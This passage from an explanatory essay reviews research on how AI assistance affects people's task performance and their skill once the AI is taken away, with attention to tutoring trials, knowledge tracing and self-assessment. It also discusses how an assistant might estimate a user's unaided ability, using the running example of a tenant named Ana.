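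They also estimate that people with GPT-4o would get 8.6% of questions wrong that they would have got right alone. In about two-thirds of those cases, GPT-4o could have answered correctly. In the data behind this estimate, nobody answered the same question both with and without GPT-4o, so the changes from right to wrong are simulated and some may be due to chance. But if the estimate is roughly right, a more accurate model wouldn't remove most of the harm.

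Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. If a stronger model gets 97% of such questions right alone, a person can raise the score by at most 3 percentage points and has many more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. The findings are more relevant to tasks where current models still make many mistakes or depend on facts that only the user has.

### Advice without a conversation

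For contrast, Riedl and Weidmann applied their approach to an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues with 1,621 people. The AI was a fixed program that showed its answer, its confidence and an explanation, and people couldn't ask it anything. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

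| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Together | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

The pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks, which is complementarity by the usual definition. But on all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people with AI did worse than people alone, so all of the gain came from questions where the AI was right. The pairs also achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they could have made by taking the AI's answer when it was right and otherwise answering as people do alone.

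A result like this depends on how often the AI is right. On the beer reviews, people gained 11.3 points when it was right and lost 13.2 when it was wrong. If they kept trusting it as much, its help would do more harm than good if it were right less than about 54% of the time. The choice of questions matters too. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 LSAT questions as a sample of all the questions that could have been on the test, the pairs' advantage over the better partner was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

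They conclude that conversation lets people gain even where the AI is wrong, while one-way advice doesn't. That may be true, since a user who can ask for the reasoning has more chances to find a mistake. But the two datasets don't isolate the effect of conversation, because they also differ in their tasks, the kinds of AI they use and how they define the AI's failures. In the older experiment, everyone saw a wrong answer on the 23 questions, whereas in ChatBench people may have seen a right answer to many of the "unsolved" ones. A direct test would give everyone the same model and questions, but let only half the people reply to the model.

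### Comparing the three when some outcomes are missing

The researchers in those experiments knew all the right answers, but in real decisions some are often impossible to observe. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2024) show how to compare a judge alone, a judge with AI and the AI alone despite these missing outcomes.

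Their method starts by choosing at random the cases in which the judge sees the AI's recommendation. Suppose the results, in invented numbers, are these:

| For every 100 cases | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then missed court | 15 | 12 |
| Released without bail, then came to court | 60 | 58 |
| Had to pay bail | 25 | 30 |

With AI, the judge wrongly released three fewer people. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain the same number of people who would come to court if released. With AI, the judge released two fewer of these people, so two more must have had to pay bail unnecessarily. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, the judge made one fewer mistake per 100 cases with AI. We can work this out without knowing how many of the people who had to pay bail would have come to court anyway.

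The AI never decides a case by itself, but the researchers know what it would have recommended. Suppose it would have required bail for 20 of the 75 people the judge alone released, and 5 of those 20 missed court. The judge was wrong about 5 of them and the AI would have been wrong about the other 15, which is 10 more mistakes. Suppose the AI would also have released 8 people from whom the judge required bail. Nobody knows whether they would have missed court if released, so the AI could have made anywhere from 8 fewer mistakes than the judge on them to 8 more. In total the AI would have made between 2 and 18 more mistakes, so the judge was better whatever those 8 people would have done.

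Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a formula rated people's risk from their age and criminal history. Seeing the formula's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model deciding in the judge's place would also have done worse. These results come from interim data from one county.

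The method works only if the AI affects the result through the decision alone. That assumption is reasonable for bail if the people arrested don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation. The method could also suit a tenants' charity deciding which cases to take on, as long as the AI only advised on the choice. It doesn't suit Ana's main question, because the assistant changes how well she argues her case as well as whether she files it. To compare the three arrangements for her, researchers would need to observe cases prepared by people alone, by people with the assistant, and by the assistant alone.

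### Predicting what a user will manage

An assistant can't predict how well a user will do a task with its help just from how well it can do the task itself. Equally accurate AI led to a loss on hotel reviews and a gain on birds, and most of the medical models' knowledge never reached their users. Novices in the biology trials also often scored below the best model. The assistant shouldn't tell Ana that she will win just because it can find a winning argument in her file.

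Ana's solo ability isn't enough to predict how well she will do with AI either. Skilled consultants did worse with GPT-4 on the business problem, while many people in ChatBench who did badly alone did well with AI. Solo ability still helps somewhat with the prediction. In one version of Riedl and Weidmann's model, a difference in solo ability counts for a little less than half as much when people have AI as when they don't. An assistant that sees Ana struggle with her first draft can reasonably lower its estimate of how well she will do with its help, but by less than if she were going to work alone.

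The best evidence would be a direct measurement of how well people like Ana do the task with an AI's help, but few assistants will have that measurement for a particular task. Without it, the assistant can consider which parts of the task depend on her. She may not mention that she paid the deposit in cash, because she doesn't know it matters. She may drop a good argument because it sounds too technical, or keep a bad one because the assistant wrote it fluently.

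The assistant can address each of these problems, for example by asking Ana how she paid or by pointing out which of its claims she should check against her lease. Its forecast should therefore assume the questions and checks it intends to use. If it only answers what she asks, it should expect her result to be further below its own than if it first finds out what she has left out.

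## What people can do after the help is taken away

Experiments on joint performance end while people still have the AI, so they can't show how Ana would do if the court took her phone. A withdrawal experiment can, because researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. In the notation from Ana's case, they compare Y(practice with AI, no AI) with Y(practice alone, no AI).

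The AI group is compared with a group that practiced in the ordinary way, whereas Ana's 30% followed a month with neither help nor practice. So when the AI group does worse on the final test, its members may just have learned less than the others, without losing any ability they already had.

### Three experiments with fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three of these experiments, with 1,222 people altogether. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three problems, which served as the test. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on right answers, so the researchers treated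 skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Test without AI | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is unreliable. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because someone who couldn't do fractions could still get the answers from GPT-5. If the same share of the AI group would have been excluded without AI, about 44 such people stayed in. If all of them had scored zero on the test, the other 141 would have averaged about 75%, which is no worse than the group without AI. That assumption is extreme,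 but it shows the exclusions alone could explain the gap.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude, removing 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with solutions to the easy problems and took it away before the test, in case losing something was enough to put people off. The gap in scores fell to 6 points but remained statistically significant. On a three-question test, that is about one extra wrong answer for every six people. The difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

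The third experiment gave 201 people reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admission test. The AI group scored significantly lower and skipped significantly more questions. But this time the comparison group's sidebar held test-taking tips, such as reading the question first. The tips were basic, but they may account for some of the 13-point gap.

The evidence that people score lower is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up, which comes mainly from the reading experiment. All three tests came immediately after the AI was taken away, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

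### People who chose hints and people who chose answers

After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| Comparison group, no AI available | 277 | 77% |

People who took answers scored 11 points lower than people who took hints, but nobody assigned them to either habit, so the habit may not have caused the gap. The people in the third row, who ignored the AI, practised fractions alone just as the comparison group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. Using AI can't have caused that difference. They were probably better at fractions or more interested in them, and by the same reasoning, the people who took answers may have been weaker or less interested from the start. The groups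 did about equally well on the three easy problems, but someone who is fairly good at fractions would do as well on those as someone who is very good.

Much of this research has the same weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that three of the studies it compares randomized the kind of AI access people had, but none randomized who did the thinking. In the Connect Four and Othello study, Li and colleagues found no reliable gain or loss on average once the AI was gone. Players who thought aloud on at least 40% of their turns did better than people who never had the AI, but they too had chosen to think aloud that often.

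In that study, players who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). This result is useful for forecasting even if the relationship isn't causal. An assistant that has seen a user do well with its help shouldn't take that success as a sign that the user can manage alone.

### Assigning the kind of help

Researchers can't easily force people to think, but they can choose a tool that withholds answers. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested such a tool with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*, one group practised with a plain chatbot, another with a tutor version that had input from teachers and gave hints, and a third with ordinary resources such as the textbook.

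Students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, then scored 17% worse on the test, according to KQED. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems. Trattner notes that they largely avoided the loss on the test, but their lead in practice didn't carry over to it. A teacher who judged the tools by practice scores would have ranked both far above studying without AI.

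The students didn't choose their tool, so the difference between the chatbots is much better evidence than the split in the fraction experiment. But unlike the plain version, the tutor version both withheld answers and drew on teachers' guidance, and we can't tell from the trial how much each of these mattered.

A newer trial by Cao and colleagues (2026) casts doubt on the idea that hints alone made the difference. Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe it in the November 2026 edition of Stanford University's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. In the trial, 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some got the correct answer and an explanation straight away, while others got encouragement and hints first. The students who got hints first felt more independent and put in more mental effort, but they learned less and did worse on the later test. An answer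 with a good explanation may teach more than a vague hint, so always preferring hints to answers is too simple a rule for Ana's assistant.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. Since nobody knew the library beforehand, the AI group had learned less about how it worked rather than lost skill they already had.

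### A course tutor that few students opened

The largest of these trials is also the hardest to interpret. In fall 2025 the University of Maryland tested an AI tutor before offering it to all its students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would have the tutor in their classes. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and used materials the instructor selected.

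Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, about enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college.

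In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that the trial doesn't support its main claims. Only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor, and about 40% of those had just one session. Few instructors turned on the mode that guides students towards an answer, and only two still had it on at the end of term. Bartanen would have expected so little use to have no measurable effect.

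A rough calculation supports this objection. If access lowered grades only through the students who used the tutor, the average user must have lost 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations. That would move a typical student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. It is hard to believe that a few questions to a chatbot could lower grades that much.

Access might have worked in another way, such as by changing how instructors taught. The two groups of instructors may also have differed from the start. Comparing sections of the same course accounts for differences between courses, but not for differences in how strictly instructors grade. With only 15 instructors in each group, one group could easily have more strict graders by chance, and adding students to the classes wouldn't fix that.

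The trial also didn't take away any AI help. Final grades reflected a whole term, during which students in both groups could presumably use ChatGPT or another chatbot. The result is a good reason for a university to ask whether its tutor is worth having, but weak evidence about what students can do alone after using AI.

### Trials where AI tutoring raised unaided scores

Other trials have found gains. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test with prizes for good performance. Some had only the text, some had an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor. Having the tutor raised test scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than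 those who had to wait, although making people try alone first is a common recommendation.

In a trial included in the Stanford review, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI knew more about the topic afterwards, and still did a week later. An earlier trial with fewer than 200 Harvard students found a much larger effect. KQED reports that they learned more than twice as much physics from an AI tutor in their dorm as from the usual class, and in less time.

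The trials that found gains used the AI differently from those that found losses. In the economics and physics trials, it explained material that students would otherwise have learned from a text or a class. In the fraction experiments, it could do people's exercises for them, although they were supposed to improve by doing the exercises themselves. This difference could explain why the results varied, but the trials also differed in their students, subjects and tools.

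Walker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 52 papers with strong causal evidence, 42 of them about students' use of AI. They judge that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. Several trials of AI tutors found no benefit over ordinary materials. In one, an AI tutor on a mathematics platform improved results on practised material only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

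The advice has become less clear-cut as evidence has accumulated. In March 2026, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) described tools designed for teaching as more promising than general chatbots. By November, after results such as Cao's, the review said that teaching tools don't always do better.

Most of the newer trials involved university students, and many of the papers are preprints. Follow-up tests usually came within a week, if at all, so the review can't show whether gains or losses last. The review is still a better guide than the many meta-analyses that average such studies. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 of these meta-analyses, all of which had found that AI helps. The audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

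### Endoscopists before and after AI

Students and volunteers in short experiments are mostly learning something, so researchers need to study experts over a longer period to find out whether AI can weaken a skill that people already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss in doctors.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, when they used AI for some patients but not others, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence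 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This measure matters to patients because a doctor can't remove a growth that nobody has found. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same six months. Detection may have fallen for some other reason, such as the season or a trend that had already begun.

The patients may also have changed. If doctors find an adenoma in 35% of high-risk patients and 15% of the rest, a drop in the share of high-risk patients from 67% to 37% would lower the overall rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, even if the doctors performed just as well. That would be a large shift, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured, though they couldn't adjust for those they hadn't.

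### Lost practice, lower persistence and lost skill

A lower score after AI has at least three possible explanations, and they have different remedies.

| Explanation | What has happened | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | The person never learned the skill, because the AI did the exercises | A group that neither practises nor uses AI |
| Lower persistence | The person could do the task but gives up sooner | Rewards for correct answers on the test |
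| Lost skill | The person could do the task before and no longer can | The same solo test before and after, with a comparison group |

Lost practice explains the programmers' results well, and there is also evidence of it outside experiments. FutureEd describes a study of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but a graphing problem takes a screenshot and then some drawing. From early 2023, students spent less time practising word problems relative to graphing problems. According to the Stanford review, they also did relatively worse on word problems in supervised tests. The comparison isn't a randomized trial, but a general decline in students' ability or effort wouldn't explain why practice time and test performance diverged between the two kinds of problem.

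An experiment can only distinguish lost practice from active harm if it includes a third group that doesn't practise. If people score 60% after practising with AI and 70% after practising alone, the AI may have reduced their learning by 10 points. If people who didn't practise also score 60%, the AI group learned nothing. If the group that didn't practise scores 65%, practising with AI left people worse off than not practising.

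Persistence is harder to separate from ability, because someone who skips a problem also fails to solve it. In the second fraction experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others. In the reading experiment, the figures were 83% and 90%. So skipping explains only part of the gap, though people can also give up by entering a careless answer. A better test would randomly offer half of each group a bonus for every correct answer, and if the bonus closed the gap, the problem would be effort.

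Lost skill is the most worrying explanation and the one with the least evidence. Adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the short experiments provide little evidence about it. The endoscopy study covers a more plausible period but lacks a comparison group. Hospitals could provide one by randomly choosing which of them get the AI first and testing doctors at every hospital without it throughout the rollout.

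Forbidding AI for months may be impractical, as it was in the programming trials. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests another approach. The researchers tested people on logic puzzles alone, let them request AI help at a randomly assigned cost, then tested them alone again. On the last test, people who had requested help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. That difference could reflect who chose to ask rather than the effect of the help. But because the cost was assigned at random, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who faced a high cost with everyone who faced a low one, if a higher cost leads fewer people to ask.

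### When the help stays available

There is good reason to protect the skills that later learning depends on, even when a machine can do the task. For example, children need fractions in order to learn algebra. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* uses this example to answer the common objection that tests without AI measure something people no longer need, much as few adults need to do long division without a calculator.

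For Ana's single claim, the value of the hints depends mostly on how likely she is to lose the assistant. Suppose her chance of winning with the assistant is 75% however she spent the month before, and she is 95% sure of having it at the hearing. Her overall chance of winning is then about 72% if the assistant did the work for her that month and 74% if it gave her hints, a difference of only about two points. If there is a 50% chance that the court will let her use the assistant, her overall chances are 48.5% and 65%, so the month of hints adds more than 16 points.

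This calculation assumes that losing skill doesn't affect how well Ana does with the assistant, which may be wrong. In ChatBench, people who did better alone also tended to do better with AI. A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas is less likely to notice one that the AI has missed. If a month of having everything done for her leaves Ana unable to recognize a bad argument, her 75% with the assistant will fall too, even if she never loses access. To measure this, researchers would have to give the AI back after the solo test, plant some mistakes in its advice, and see who catches them.

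## Judging a user's ability from inside the conversation

Researchers can find out what people can do without an AI by taking it away and testing them. An assistant usually can't tell from inside a conversation, because most of the work it sees from a user is work it has already helped with. Suppose an assistant and a user named Ana have written four letters to her landlord, all clear and correct. The letters would look the same whether Ana had learned to write them herself or had pasted in the landlord's replies and sent back whatever the assistant produced.

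Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different facts about people would produce the same data, so collecting more of the same data doesn't show which facts are true. In an invented example, someone who has mastered a task succeeds 95% of the time with help and 90% alone, while someone who hasn't mastered it succeeds 20% of the time alone.

| Users who have mastered the task | Success with help among those who haven't | Success with help, all users | Success alone, all users |
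|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 86% | 27% |
| 40% | 80% | 86% | 48% |
| 70% | 65% | 86% | 69% |

If each user brought one task, a company could watch a million people succeed 86% of the time with the AI's help and still not know whether they would succeed 27% or 69% of the time alone. Following the same people over many tasks would tell the company somewhat more, because those who haven't mastered that kind of task would fail more often. But it would learn much more by seeing some of them work without the AI.

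In a single conversation, the assistant can draw on the record of Ana's work, what she says about herself, and its own judgement of how hard the task is and how skilled she seems.

### What a correct answer shows when there was help

Tutoring software has faced this problem for decades. A common approach is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which treats a skill as something a student either has or hasn't mastered and updates the probability of mastery after each answer. It uses four numbers:

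- the prior, which is the probability that the student had mastered the skill before answering
- the learning rate, which is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered the skill does so after an attempt
- the guess rate, which is the chance of a correct answer without mastery
- the slip rate, which is the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery

If m is the prior, g the guess rate and s the slip rate, the probability of mastery after a correct answer is

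m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g].

Suppose there is a 0.40 probability that Ana has mastered writing a formal demand for her deposit. If she writes a good one alone, where the guess rate is 0.2 and the slip rate is 0.1, the probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. If she writes an equally good one with help, the guess rate might be 0.8 and the slip rate 0.05, and the probability rises only to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.48) = 0.44.

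| Starting from 0.40 | After a good letter | After a bad letter |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| With help | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Most people who have help write a good letter, so if Ana had help, we learn little about her ability from a good letter but still learn a lot from a bad one.

The difference grows as the conversation goes on. If Ana writes five good letters with help and the software treats them as her own work, it will estimate the probability of mastery at above 0.99. If it uses the rates for assisted work, its estimate will be 0.61. Leaving aside anything she learns along the way, nine assisted successes provide as much evidence as one unaided success. If the assistant writes every letter in full, people succeed equally often whether or not they have mastered the skill, so even a hundred good letters would provide no evidence of mastery.

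Beck, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *Does help help?*, built help into a model of this kind. They point out that help can support the current attempt and can also teach something that carries over to later problems. In the terms used here, the first effect changes the guess and slip rates, and the second changes the learning rate. Suppose a hint gives Ana a 0.3 chance of mastering the skill if she hasn't already, and dictating the letter gives her a 0.02 chance. After one good letter with help, the probability of mastery is then 0.61 if she had the hint and 0.45 if she had the dictation. (For simplicity, this uses the same guess rate for both kinds of help.)

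A request for help is also evidence that the user lacks the skill. In an earlier paper on the same project, Chang, Beck and colleagues noted that children using a reading tutor often asked for help with words they didn't know. Comparing words that received help with words that didn't could therefore make help look harmful, because the helped words would tend to be harder. Suppose the probability that a user has mastered a skill is 0.40, and that 60% of people who lack the skill ask for help, compared with 20% of those who have it. A request then lowers the probability of mastery to 0.18.

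A request for help is weaker evidence that the user lacks a skill when it is made to a chatbot, because people also ask chatbots for help with things they could easily do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on 47% of simple tasks, with no evidence that it saved them time or effort. If half of the users who had mastered the skill asked for help anyway, a request would lower the probability of mastery only to 0.36.

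Success with AI help can be slight evidence that a user can't do the task alone. In the Connect Four and Othello study, players who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it. This could happen if people who can't do a task copy the AI's answer and are right 95% of the time, while people who can do it rely on themselves and are right 90% of the time. A correct answer would then lower the probability that the user can do the task from 0.40 to 0.39. In ChatBench, however, people who did better with AI also tended to do better alone, so an assistant can't assume either pattern without evidence about the task.

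### Tracing knowledge in tutoring conversations

Ordinary knowledge tracing needs exercises that a computer can mark. To apply it to conversations, Scarlatos and Baker (2024) used a language model to label which skills each exchange involved and whether the student had answered correctly, and checked the labels against experts' labels. They then trained another model, LLMKT, which predicted the student's next answer significantly better than older methods did (*Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*).

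*Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) added an estimate of how hard the tutor's next question is. The system prompts a language model to describe the student's ability in one word, and subtracts the model's score for "BAD" from its score for "GOOD" to get an ability, θ. It gets a difficulty, d, in the same way from "HARD" and "EASY". It then calculates the chance of a correct answer as L(α(θ − d)), the same kind of formula Riedl and Weidmann used for ChatBench. L turns any number into a probability, and α sets how much the gap between ability and difficulty matters.

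Huang and colleagues measured how often the system gave a randomly picked correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. On conversations with real students from a mathematics platform, the system scored 65.3%, compared with 64.9% for LLMKT and between 52% and 56% for methods that don't use a language model. On conversations where GPT-3.5 played the student, it scored 76.6%. The two sets of conversations differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to trust a method that has only been tested on simulated students.

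A score of 65% is useful for choosing a tutor's next question but is a weak basis for telling someone they will pass an exam. The system also predicts how students will answer while a tutor is guiding them, so even perfect predictions would measure something closer to assisted ability than to what students could do alone.

### What users say about themselves

The assistant could ask Ana how well she would do alone. Her answer is useful if she can judge her own ability, but using AI might distort that judgement by making the AI's contribution feel like her own. People can badly misjudge AI's effects, as did the software developers who thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

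In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used GPT-4o to answer 20 logic questions from the LSAT, prompting it at least once for each question. On average, they got 12.98 right but thought they got 16.50 right. An earlier sample of 3,543 people had averaged 9.45 on the same questions without AI. People weren't randomly assigned to the two samples, so the difference in scores is only a rough estimate of how much the AI helped.

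Participants also estimated how many questions they would get right without AI, averaging 11.64 before the test and 11.61 after it. They overestimated their results with AI, but using it didn't make them think they could do more alone. They may have been too confident about their ability to work alone from the start, since 11.6 is about two questions above the earlier sample's average.

Ana's belief that a letter she wrote with the AI is excellent should therefore carry little weight. In this experiment, the correlation between people's estimates and their scores was 0.32, so the estimates accounted for only about 10% of the variation in scores. People who reported knowing more about the technology were, if anything, slightly worse at judging their results.

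*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes the version of this research published in 2025, which included two experiments with about 500 people. Participants could earn extra pay for judging their results accurately, so the errors don't seem to come from a lack of incentive. Most rarely prompted the AI more than once per question, and many just copied the question in, so they would have had little chance to notice its mistakes.

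Overconfidence isn't universal, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, and on average they predicted too low. The group that had AI with no extra features underestimated by 0.53 questions, and the group without AI by 0.93, but the differences across the five groups could be due to chance. People may be more cautious when predicting their score on a specific test than when judging how well they have just done.

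### Search engines and the feeling of knowing

Psychologists studied a similar effect before chatbots became common. In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil had some people look up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, and others answer without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without looking anything up. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even in experiments where their searches found nothing useful.

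The experiments didn't test whether people could give the explanations, so the higher ratings might have been accurate, although a search about zippers seems unlikely to help anyone explain tornadoes. An experiment by the psychologist Adrian Ward, which PsyPost describes, did test performance. People who had used Google on one quiz expected to do better on a second quiz without it, but they didn't.

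Other researchers have had mixed results. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found the effect again in four experiments that compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same ones without searching. *Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021) found in five experiments that people who searched for material learned less of it than people who received it directly, but were no less confident. But *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023), a review of doctors' self-assessment, lists another failed replication.

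The effect may also be small. In *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, Mattes and Pieschl (2022) had 166 people write explanations with and without the internet and rate them on a seven-point scale. Before writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction, and the p-value on a two-sided test would have been just above the usual 5% cutoff. The internet ratings were also for answers written with internet access, so they don't show what people thought they could do without it.

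Mattes and Pieschl also found that people judged their answers more accurately when they saw the rubric that graders would use. Ana may call a letter "good" because it sounds firm, while a judge would look for dates, amounts and the relevant clause of the lease. The assistant will learn more by asking whether she could list those three things without help than by asking her to rate her confidence in general.

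### Whether models know what people find hard

If Ana's work and her own opinion aren't enough to judge her ability, the assistant can also estimate how hard the task is. But if the assistant can do the task easily, it may be bad at predicting who will struggle with it.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), more than 20 language models rated the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT. The models could see the correct answers. The researchers compared the models' difficulty rankings with those based on real students' results, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relationship. The average was 0.28 overall and 0.13 for the medical questions. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44.

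The models agreed with each other more than with the students, so asking a second model is less of a check than it seems. The more advanced models tended to underestimate how hard questions were. Telling a model to imagine weak, average and strong students, then averaging its ratings, raised the correlation with actual difficulty to 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.51 for GPT-4.1, but this still leaves most of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

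A model could instead try the task while pretending to be the user, but it tends to do too well. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian children aged 8 to 11 had taken. The children answered about 69% of the questions correctly. When told to answer like a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, GPT-5.4 scored 97% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%. Random guessing scored only 38%, but its spread of scores was closer to the children's than any model's was.

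*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to models being unable to "unknow" what they have learned. Balog and Bakken limited how many points from the text a model could use when it answered, to imitate a child's limited working memory. This gave more realistic results than telling the model to act as if it had less information. The approach would be hard to use for Ana, because nobody has a list of what she does and doesn't know about tenancy law.

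Even a detailed description of a person may not be enough to judge what they can do. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and models playing pupils whose knowledge and misconceptions were set out in advance. In each conversation, the model had departed from the pupil's profile at least once. In the subtraction exercise, 67% of the departures involved knowledge or methods the pupil wasn't supposed to have, compared with 55% in the science exercise and 37% in the addition exercise.

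The researchers then gave models the moments that had caused this mistake before. In the subtraction cases, GPT-5.3-chat repeated it 62% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and between 70% and 90% of the time when also given the earlier conversation. A model that stays in character on single questions may therefore fail to do so over a long exchange, where an assistant would need the simulation.

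More capable models generally made this mistake less often, but in Balog and Bakken's tests, more capable models were less realistic. The instructions may explain the difference. A better model can follow an explicit list of misconceptions more closely, but "a typical fifth-grader" doesn't specify any mistakes to make. Xu and colleagues also chose cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, which puts that model at a disadvantage. More time to reason didn't reliably reduce the mistake, and made it slightly more common in longer conversations.

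### Inferring expertise from how people write

The way Ana phrases her questions is another clue. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025), a study of shopping assistants, gives the example of two people buying a camera. The novice describes what the camera is for, and the expert names technical features. *RecQuest* also describes a circular problem, in which an assistant needs to know someone's level to ask the questions that would reveal it.

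A user's vocabulary can make them seem more expert than they are. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes a chemistry user whom one method rated "proficient" because their questions contained advanced terms, though their real level was "competent". A method that asked follow-up questions got the level right. It asked, for example, how a mechanism works or how two similar concepts differ, which people can't answer just by knowing the right words. In a long conversation, the assistant may have supplied those words. If it has used "statutory deadline" in three letters, Ana's use of the phrase in the fourth is weak evidence that she knows when the deadline is.

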